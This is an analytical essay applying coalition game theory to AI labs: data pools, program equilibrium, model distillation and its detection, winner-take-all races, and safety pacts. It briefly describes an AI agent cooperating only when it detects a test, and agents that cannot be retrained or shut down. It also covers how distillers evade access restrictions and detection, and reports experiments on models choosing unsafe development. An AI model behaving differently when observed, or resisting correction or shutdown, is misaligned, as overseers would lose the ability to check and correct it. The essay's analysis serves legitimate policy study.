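Agents could also learn to use a mediator. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator alongside the agents and reward it for their total welfare, under constraints that encourage the agents to delegate to it. But agents cannot always replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) constructs games in which a mediator can secure an outcome against deviating groups but no exchange of messages can.

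### From readable code to language models

Program equilibrium in its original form breaks easily. If B's programmer adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs withhold. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. Such programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave the same, even if the opponents' texts differ.

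A simple program of this kind hands over the data outright 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one hands over the data outright, after 20 steps on average. Every earlier step copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A partner that always withholds gets a payoff of 6 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.25, compared with 4 when both cooperate.

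Simulation does not help if a developer shows its partners one program and runs another. Trusted execution environments partly solve this problem because the chip can sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. The partners must still trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has found a way around the chip's protections.

Agents built on language models are harder to check because they consist mostly of numerical weights, often billions of them, and reading these does not reveal what the agent will do. The same weights can also produce different behaviour under different instructions or with different tools. A signed statement would have to cover the weights, instructions and tools, and even then it would establish only which agent is running. Partners could test the agent in simulations, but an agent that can distinguish a test from a real exchange might cooperate only in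 the test. Running both in the same sealed environment, with inputs of the same form, would make them harder to tell apart.

An agent's owner can also retrain it or shut it down after it has made a commitment. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. A commitment is firmest when the program already controls the resource, such as a deposit in escrow or data inside a sealed environment. Making the agent impossible to retrain or shut down would also strengthen its commitments, but its owner could then no longer correct it if it malfunctioned. A narrow program that controls one deposit avoids most of this danger.

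Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games can also model institutions that are transparent to one another. A developer that publishes a rule to test its models if its rivals do the same resembles a program in such a game, except that its managers can rewrite the rule.

### Commitment also helps those who leave

In the three-lab example where A and B could make a private deal at C's expense, their distrust of each other protected C. A mediator could remove that protection by carrying out the private deal if both A and B delegated to it, and keeping to the common agreement for either one that delegated alone. A and B would then get 2 each, and neither could gain by cheating the other. The same device sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

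The pool worth 12 from the earlier example has the same weakness. Under the split (5.33, 4.33, 2.33), A and B could leave, earn 10 together, and gain a third of a billion dollars between them. They would have little reason to leave if each expected the other to withhold its data afterwards. Better enforcement would make leaving worthwhile, unless the pool had already used it to collect an exit fee or to bar members from signing side contracts.

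Commitment can also benefit a group at the expense of people outside it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. This promise, which sounds generous to customers, can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller.

The order in which labs commit may matter as much as which labs can commit. In the earlier example, three identical labs earn 16 together, a lone lab earns 7 beside a pair, and each earns 3 if all work alone. If A irrevocably commits to staying out, B and C do best to pool with each other, and A gets 7 instead of its equal share of 5.33. If B and C first commit to working alone unless all three pool, A can expect only 3 by staying out, so it has reason to join. That threat was hard to believe when B and C could change their minds, but a program could carry it out automatically. If all three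 labs rush to commit to staying out, each earns only 3.

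## Leakage, copying and free riding

A lab that leaves a pool stops contributing to it but may keep much of what it gained there, such as downloaded model weights, copied datasets and methods its engineers have learned. A company that never joined can acquire some of the same capability by copying the pool's products. Economists would call either one a free rider, a player that enjoys what a pool produces without bearing its costs. The passing of pooled capability to such players is leakage. (Labs can also free-ride on their rivals' caution without copying anything, which is a problem for safety pacts.)

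Members who leave with pooled capability affect stability differently from outsiders who copy it. If members can keep the capability when they leave, a departing group is worth more, and this can empty the core. An outsider that copies the capability has no share of the pool's earnings to reject, so it cannot block a proposed division of them. However, copying lowers what the pool earns and makes staying out more attractive.

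### What a departing lab keeps

Suppose that several identical labs have built a pool. Each gains G a year from the pooled capability and pays a continuing contribution c, perhaps in fresh data or engineers' time, so staying is worth G − c. A lab that leaves keeps a fraction k of the gain and pays nothing, so leaving is worth kG. If labs that leave together do no better than labs that leave one by one, a departing lab blocks the equal split exactly when

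kG > G − c.

With G = 10 and c = 3, in billions of dollars a year, each lab gets 7 by staying and would get more by leaving if k exceeds 0.7. An unequal split would not help, because giving one lab more than 7 means giving another less, so the core is empty above that threshold. At k = 0.8, for example, each of the three labs could get 8 by leaving, so keeping them all would take 24, but the pool has only 21 to distribute.

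The same condition can be written as (1 − k)G < c. The left side is the part of the gain that a lab would lose by leaving, and so the only part it keeps by contributing. At k = 0.8, a member contributes 3 a year to avoid losing 2. Doubling both G and c leaves the threshold at 0.7, so a more valuable pool is not necessarily more stable. Lower upkeep does help: if c were 1, the pool would hold until k exceeded 0.9. The threshold falls if labs that leave together can keep collaborating. With c back at 3, if that collaboration were worth an extra 1 a year to each of them, they would leave once k exceeded 0.6.

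This assumes that the pool has already been built. Before then, members have nothing to keep if they leave, and a lab that refuses to join benefits only if it can copy what the pool later produces. A pool can therefore be stable when its founders sign the agreement but become unstable once they finish the work.

A breakup wastes nothing if k consists of files and know-how that work without the pool, because all three labs can leave and still have 8 each. But k may depend on the others continuing to work together, for instance because the leaver still picks up their results through former colleagues. Suppose that a leaver gets 8 while the others stay together, but only 4 if everyone leaves. A lab that expects the others to stay will leave, and if all three reason this way, they end up with 4 each. If each lab had spent 15 to build a pool that it planned to use for three years, it would have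 expected to receive 21 but received only 12. Founders who foresee this may never build the pool.

### When capability goes stale

The capability a departing member keeps also loses value as newer models appear. The table shows the payoffs over three years if the member initially keeps 90 per cent of the gain.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the pool | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
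| Leave; capability loses 10% of its value a year | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 24.39 |
| Leave; capability loses half its value a year | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 15.75 |

The relevant k is the average share of the gain that a leaver keeps over the period it cares about. That average is 81 per cent with slow decay, above the threshold of 70 per cent, and about 53 per cent with fast decay, below it. A lab that needs money this year might leave in either case, because it would get 9 this year by leaving and 7 by staying. The same is true of a lab in a pool with a known end date, once the final year begins.

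Fast progress can therefore stabilise a pool, as long as the pool keeps producing something new. If it only maintains what it has shared, its members' copies go out of date no faster than the original.

### Copying from outside

Copying can weaken this protection. Suppose an outside company copies the pool's models well enough to gain 4 a year, without contributing anything. It would accept an offer of membership on equal terms, worth 7, but would stay out if copying brought it 8. Its cheaper product may also take customers from everyone who uses the pooled capability, reducing the gain from 10 to 8. Members then net 5, a leaver keeps 8k, and the threshold for leaving drops from 0.7 to 0.625. A former member could also copy the pool's models to keep its capability current without paying for the pool's updates.

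The usual method is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher many prompts, records the answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades in training. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from Alibaba. The student acquires only selected skills from the teacher.

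### What the evidence on distillation supports

Much of the public argument concerns *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued in September. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also allege that the companies evaded regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

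The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of these campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. But the amount of data a company collected doesn't show how much its models improved as a result. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, but not within the stated period.

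The most specific figures come from Anthropic, which says it is a victim. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six companies. MiniMax accounts for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, whose R1 model first drew wide attention to the practice, for about 150,000, or 1 per cent. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and in some cases from what other firms had seen. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP, adds 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The report describes all these counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

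The six companies did not respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to NDTV Profit's *China Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models*. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral and common technique. The ministry also said that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

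Chinese developers almost certainly use American models' outputs. In a review published by The Straits Times, Reuters journalists found descriptions of the practice among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Sources disagree about how much it contributes to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence supports the claim that outsiders copy on a large scale, but it gives no reliable figure for what a copier gains.

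### How long an advantage stays exclusive

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long a pool's advantage might last. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Four months corresponds to 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Four months may also be too short overall, because *How far behind are open models*, which compares private and public tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

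Copying is only one of the factors that determine the lag. The open-weight models in Epoch's data include some from OpenAI and Google, which publish weights by choice. Developers also learn from published research, hire each other's staff and make the same discoveries independently. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as GPT-5 about six months later, although Moonshot trained it with roughly a tenth of the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-5. Distillation or better algorithms could explain this, and the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Even perfect protection against copying would therefore lengthen the period of exclusivity only somewhat.

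A short period of exclusivity can both strengthen and weaken a pool. If the gain comes entirely from having something that competitors lack, a leaver's advantage lasts about four months, so its average k over the first year is at most a third, well below the threshold of 0.7. Members who receive a new advance every four months always have something exclusive. But an outsider willing to stay four months behind gets the earlier advances without contributing to the pool. Some of the gain may also not depend on exclusivity. For example, a method that halves a lab's training costs still saves it money after everyone else has learned it.

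### What each remedy changes

With staged access, members receive the pooled capability in parts, so an early leaver takes less with it. Suppose that members receive a third of the capability at the start of each of three years, that it does not become outdated, and that a leaver keeps 90 per cent of what it has received. A lab that leaves right after the first delivery gets 3 a year, or 9 in total, compared with 11 for staying all three years. But by leaving right after the second, it gets 6 a year for the remaining two years, or 12, compared with 10.67 for staying. Staging has therefore postponed the departure by a year. To prevent it, the pool would need to withhold something valuable until the end, or never finish delivering.

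Hosted access goes further, because members use a model that runs on the pool's servers and never receive its weights. A lab that leaves immediately loses access to the model, but it keeps what its engineers have learned and any outputs it has stored, and it can use those outputs for distillation. All the alleged distillation campaigns against Claude used hosted access.

Hosts are getting better at limiting such extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its defences reduce harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic restricts the movement of Claude's reasoning transcripts, which distillers value most, between accounts and screens for attempts to extract them. It has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation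 attacks against Claude*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the result comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the defences will work. A 90 per cent cut in data may also reduce copied capability by less than 90 per cent, because the first examples usually teach a student model the most. The Shanghai researchers needed only a few thousand answers.

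These defences suit a company with anonymous customers better than they suit a pool. The advisory's warning signs include round-the-clock use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also include enterprise-scale traffic from a single subscription. A member lab that uses the pooled model heavily for legitimate research could show similar signs. The agencies also suggest sending suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, but members who suspected this was happening to them would have less reason to contribute.

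An exit fee charges a lab for leaving without changing k. At k = 0.9, a fee of 2 a year removes the gain from leaving. A fee equal to the lab's contribution is always enough, because k cannot exceed 1 and the lab would have to keep paying its dues after it left. A court can also easily verify whether the fee was paid. However, labs may hesitate to join a pool that is expensive to leave, and the fee does not apply to outsiders that never signed the agreement.

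Continuing updates lower k because what a leaver took goes out of date, but they also cost money. If updates cut the average k from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise the contribution from 3 to 4, staying is worth 6 and leaving 5, so members stay. If they raise the contribution to 6 instead, staying is worth only 4, which is less than leaving is worth and less than the 7 that staying was worth before the updates.

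Copiers' behaviour offers some indirect evidence that access to new models matters. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but did not. One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Both cases suggest that a company relying on copied capability has to keep copying. But Z.AI still released a smaller model that month. A former pool member with weights and trained engineers would also start in a stronger position than a company that had only collected outputs.

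### Copying as a reason to stay together

The threat of copying can also give rivals a reason to cooperate. In April 2026, Hindustan Times carried a Bloomberg report, under the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The exchange was still limited, partly because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The three agencies' advisory later recommended this kind of sharing.

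In the earlier example, a lab with k = 0.9 gets 9 by leaving and 7 by staying. Now suppose that copying reduces each lab's payoff by 4 a year if the lab defends itself alone and by 1 if it belongs to a joint defence. The lab then gets 6 by staying and 5 by leaving. Even a lab that kept the whole gain would do no better by leaving.

The result depends on whether the defence protects only its members. If it deters copiers from attacking anyone, a leaver also loses only 1, and the threshold returns to 0.7. But it may be more likely that the defence diverts copiers to labs outside it. Anthropic has argued that uneven protection pushes distillers towards less protected services, as Zhou reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). If so, a lab outside the joint defence suffers more because the others are inside it. The mechanism is plausible,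 although Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it pays for its own defences and competitors may not.

Detection data is also unusually easy to pool. A lab gives up little by sharing it, and it probably goes stale quickly, because distillers replace banned accounts with new ones. A lab that left would keep a list of old accounts but lose the warnings about new ones, so c and k are both small. Labs give up more when they contribute model weights and training methods, which also stay useful for longer. Cooperation on detection is therefore weak evidence that the same companies could sustain a pool of capabilities.

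Developers may not even agree on who the copiers are. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that when OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from the coding company Cursor, it noted that Elon Musk had admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company, xAI. A joint defence that included OpenAI and xAI would have to share its detection methods with a lab that might want to evade them.

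## Races in which only relative position pays

A joint defence against copiers can benefit every lab that joins it, but some prizes cannot benefit every participant. In a game with relative-position payoffs, a player's reward depends on its rank rather than on how much it achieves. The extreme case is a winner-take-all contest, in which the side that finishes first gets the whole prize, however narrow its lead.

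If the size of the prize is also fixed, whatever one group wins, the rest lose. The game is then constant-sum, meaning v(S) + v(N without S) = v(N) for every coalition S.

Suppose that a constant-sum game has a division in its core. Coalition S must then receive at least v(S), and the remaining players at least v(N without S). These two minimums add up to v(N), so S receives exactly v(S). The same holds for every coalition, so each player gets exactly what it could get alone, and every coalition is worth exactly the sum of what its members could get alone. If any coalition is worth more than that sum, the core is empty.

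### Two fields of three labs

Suppose the side with more compute wins a prize of 1, and labs A, B and C hold 5, 4 and 3 units. Any two of them beat the third, by 9 to 3, 8 to 4 or 7 to 5. Each lab is worth nothing alone and any pair is worth 1, so this is the majority game again, and its core is empty. C is as useful a partner as A, so A's extra compute gives it no claim to a larger share.

Now let the labs hold 7, 2 and 2 units. A beats the other two even if they pool their units, so every coalition that includes A is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth nothing. The core contains one division, in which A takes everything. It is stable because A can win alone, so the others have nothing to offer it.

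In the first field, A would need more than 7 units to reach this position. With exactly 7, it would tie with B and C combined. If the two sides then split the prize equally, B and C would be worth 0.5 as a coalition but nothing separately, so the core would still be empty.

These worths assume that the labs outside a coalition unite against it. If B and C stayed apart, A could leave and win the whole prize with 5 units against their 4 and 3. But B and C could also win it by leaving together, so the core is empty under either assumption. The three labs might still stay together if they look ahead, as the three politicians do in Ray and Vohra's example. If A and B shut out C, A could then beat B by 5 units to 4, so B has a reason not to join A against C.

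### A disaster that only full cooperation prevents

Racing labs may also share a danger. Suppose any m of n identical labs can win a prize of 1, but a disaster destroys the prize with probability p unless all n cooperate. The full pool is then worth 1, a group of at least m labs that leaves is worth 1 − p, and a smaller group is worth nothing.

Because the labs are identical, the equal split is stable if any division is. It gives a group of m labs m/n, and they could expect 1 − p by leaving. Larger groups receive more under the equal split but expect no more outside. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when m/n ≥ 1 − p, or

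p ≥ 1 − m/n.

| Labs needed to win | Smallest p at which the full pool is stable |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 51 of 100 | 0.49 |

When a bare majority can win, the more labs there are, the greater the danger must be for them all to keep cooperating. At p = 0.2, all three labs in the first row would be better off on average if they cooperated, but two of them could always gain by leaving.

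The threshold depends on the set-up. If the full pool still faced a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two of three labs would stay only if p were at least 0.4. If a disaster also cost each lab an existing business worth 1, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/9. In the field with 7, 2 and 2 units, the small labs have bargaining power whenever p is above zero. A can still win alone, but it needs their help to avoid the disaster, so they could obtain up to p between them.

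The formula also assumes the labs agree about p. Suppose A estimates it at 0.2, and B and C each estimate it at 0.4. With three labs, any two of which can win, a stable division exists if the estimates average at least 1/3, and these average exactly that. The only stable division is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the lab least worried about disaster gets the most. A therefore has a reason to play down the danger. But if A convinced the others that its estimate was 0.1, no division would be stable.

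m must exceed half of n because two separate groups cannot both win. If any two of four labs could win, the formula would give a threshold of 0.5, but a departing pair might face a rival pair and win only half the time. If the labs left behind always united, the threshold would be 0.25, set by departing trios.

Finally, the prize must be divisible. Labs can split revenue, but they cannot all be the sole owner of a decisive system. They could draw lots for it, or let one lab own it and pay the others, but after the race is over the losers would have to honor the draw, or the owner would have to make the promised payments.

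### Allies who fight over what they have won

If the allies cannot rely on promises to share the prize, they will fight each other after winning the race. *Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics 2002) models this as a contest among three players. Each player chooses how much effort to make, and effort lowers its payoff. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, with each player's effort weighted by strength. Two players may agree to defeat the third first and then fight each other for the prize.

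With three equally strong players and a prize of 1, a three-way fight gives each a one-in-three chance of winning and a payoff of 0.22 after subtracting effort. If B and C ally against A, beating A is worth only 0.375 to each of them, because they must then fight each other for the prize, with even odds and further effort. Each also hopes the other will do more of the work against A. Both therefore hold back, and together they beat A only 46 per cent of the time. Each ally's payoff falls to 0.15, while A's rises to 0.41.

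When Esteban and Sákovics varied the players' strengths numerically, they found no case in which two players both wanted to ally. The outsider always gained, and the allies' combined payoff always fell. An alliance between equally strong players failed even when they partly valued each other's victory, unless their interests coincided completely. Two players could thus be worth less together than apart, so the usual assumption of superadditivity is doubtful here. Konrad and Kovenock (2009) call the broader difficulty "the alliance formation puzzle".

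The result depends on the second fight, between the allies, and on each ally's freedom to choose its effort. In earlier work, Esteban and Sákovics found that alliances may form if the allies can share the prize peacefully, at least when the third player is much weaker than the two together. In other models, alliances form because each player's effort is fixed and allies gain strength by combining. Two labs that set up a joint company with fixed shares are therefore in a better position than two that agree only to catch the leader first.

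### The threat of losing shared technology

Allies may also stay together because they would lose some other benefit by leaving. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) models identical players who can cooperate in two ways. Members of an alliance combine their efforts and split the prize equally if they win. Members of a technology partnership have a lower cost of effort, which falls further as the partnership grows. Without partnerships, no alliance is stable, because some member always gains by leaving while the rest stay together.

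Dollinger then lets the remaining partners expel a player that leaves the alliance. The effect depends on whether the cost of effort is linear, so that each further unit costs the same, or quadratic, so that doubling effort quadruples its cost. The table applies the model to ten labs that compete for a prize of 1 and have formed one alliance and one technology partnership.

| One lab's payoff | Linear costs | Quadratic costs |
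|---|---|---|
| It stays | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It leaves and keeps the technology | 0.81 | 0.375 |
| It leaves and loses the technology | 0.25 | 0.055 |

With linear costs, a lab gains by leaving even if it loses the technology. The other nine labs can then produce effort at a ninth of the lone lab's cost, but each would receive only a ninth of the prize. These two effects cancel, so the lone lab wins half the time. Linear costs also lead to extreme free riding, in which only the members with the lowest costs contribute.

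With quadratic costs, large efforts are disproportionately expensive, so the nine labs that stay allied benefit from splitting the work. A lab that leaves wins only one time in ten and still has to pay for its effort, so it does better by staying. Dollinger proves that the prospect of competing alone against the rest keeps an alliance of all the players stable, however many there are.

The threat to expel a lab that leaves the partnership is easier to believe than the threats behind the alpha and gamma assumptions, because the nine remaining labs get about 0.099 each if they expel it and 0.054 if they do not. But expulsion deters leaving only if the lab cannot take the technology with it. A lab that has already copied the weights and methods is closer to the case in the middle row of the table, where a lab gains by leaving under both kinds of cost.

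Giving every technology partner a veto over departures would hold the alliance together even with linear costs, but few companies would sign such a contract. The alliance would also be stable if each member expected the others to break up after a departure. In all these cases, an alliance of every player ends the contest, so nobody spends anything on winning. Dollinger's examples include peace between countries and bid-rigging between firms, so a stable alliance is not necessarily good for outsiders.

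### Racing at the expense of safety

In an AI race, teams may compete by cutting safety work to move faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early formal account of this in their 2016 paper *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, the first team to build a powerful AI gains so much that every team has a reason to skimp on precautions, even though doing so makes a disaster more likely.

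Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches the full range of human abilities. Splitting a fixed stock of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and makes AGI more dangerous if it arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation and commitment devices can improve welfare in some of the cases studied.

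That is an argument for pooling from society's point of view, but it does not imply that the firms could agree on shares. In the disaster example, the full pool is better for the labs as a group at any p above zero, but it is stable only above the threshold.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing technology companies in a simple race. In total, 340 people completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

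The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives nine rounds on average. The company in front won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

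The table compares expected earnings over nine rounds with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival that is always Safe | Observed share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour. Unsafe play was more common at 10 per cent, a condition the researchers added later.

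The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a cautious rival wins the whole prize instead of half, and this adds at most a 10 per cent risk of a setback. When the risk is 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so this version is hardly a dilemma.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with more than twice the odds in one version of the analysis. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but this result was only just statistically significant and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind tended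 to go with less Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The experiment shows how hard it is to maintain restraint without an agreement, especially after one player stops holding back. It provides less evidence about coalitions, because the players could not communicate, sign a contract or share resources, and there was no third player to offer either of them a better deal. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas the disaster in the earlier example destroys a prize that everyone might have shared.

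### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models.

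The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano hardly changed its choices as the risk changed, while Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its mix of strategies differed from the human players' mix.

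A one-sentence instruction about the company's attitude to risk also had a large effect, even on GPT-5-nano. Changing it from the most cautious description to the most daring raised a model's rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. An agreement between the owners of such agents would therefore have to cover the agents' instructions as well as the choice of model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of cases respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as players were added, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. These agents couldn't form alliances either, so the larger races do not test whether two would combine against a third.

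It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The seven models may have done better, but their choices alone cannot show whether they were weighing the risk or reacting to words such as "safe".

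### How far AI development is winner-take-all

Real AI development mixes contested prizes with shared gains, and the full pool can be unstable despite those gains. Suppose that any two of three labs can take a prize W from the third, and that full cooperation adds a further gain g, such as fewer accidents or lower costs. Each pair will leave unless it receives at least W, so the three labs together need at least 1.5W. The core is therefore non-empty only when W + g ≥ 1.5W, or g ≥ W/2. If the prize is 10 billion dollars a year, full cooperation must add at least 5 billion a year. The disaster example is the case where W = 1 − p and g = p.

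Evidence from 2026 suggests that the technical lead itself is not winner-take-all. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a leading lab's advantage usually doesn't last long. But MiniMax's alleged haste to copy Anthropic's newest model suggests that being first still matters.

Neither observation shows what a much more capable system would be worth. A four-month lead could be decisive if the system a lab built in that time could speed up its own development, or if a government used it to gain a lasting military advantage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China.

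In a constant-sum game with only two players, the core is never empty, because the only coalitions are each player alone and the pair, and the pair is worth exactly what the two are worth apart. If cooperation also prevents a disaster, the two players have a gain to share, and no third party can lure either of them away. Their remaining obstacle is enforcing the agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Five or six labs with similar resources must deal with both enforcement and shifting coalitions.

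*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, questions the common argument that AI developers must keep going because somebody else will build the technology if they stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose, however, that a lab's rival is racing, and that joining in would raise the lab's chance of finishing first from zero to a half but also raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 30 per cent. The lab would then have a 35 per cent chance of finishing first without a disaster. If a disaster would lose it more than 3.5 times the value of the prize, the 10-point increase in risk outweighs that chance, and the lab does better to stay out.

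How labs cooperate is further, but ambiguous, evidence about whether only relative position pays. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all gain from sharing data on who is copying their models, which would be impossible if everything one of them won came from the other two. But this cooperation would also make sense in a constant-sum race that included the Chinese developers, with the three American companies acting as one coalition.

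## Safety pacts among developers

Racing developers can agree to limit themselves jointly, for instance by slowing training or delaying releases until safety tests are complete. Such a safety pact pools their commitments, and it also benefits labs that never signed it, because it makes a disaster less likely for everyone. The pact's size therefore depends on whether members want to stay and whether outsiders want to join.

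d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, defined a condition for each choice. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. If M(k) is a member's payoff when k firms cooperate and O(k) is an outsider's, the conditions are

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k) and M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

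In their model, the cartel restricts output to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price and earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed in 1950 that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Even so, a stable cartel always exists when a finite number of firms have identical costs. One way to find it is to start with a single firm and add others one at a time until no outsider would gain by joining or none is left. Because the last firm to join gained by doing so and all the firms have the same costs, no member would gain by leaving. Members stay because their own departure would lower the price. In one of the examples, the stable cartel has three members, however many other firms there are.

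In 1993, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied this kind of test to environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. Barrett did the same in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Safety pacts between developers are structured much like these treaties.

### Four labs out of eight

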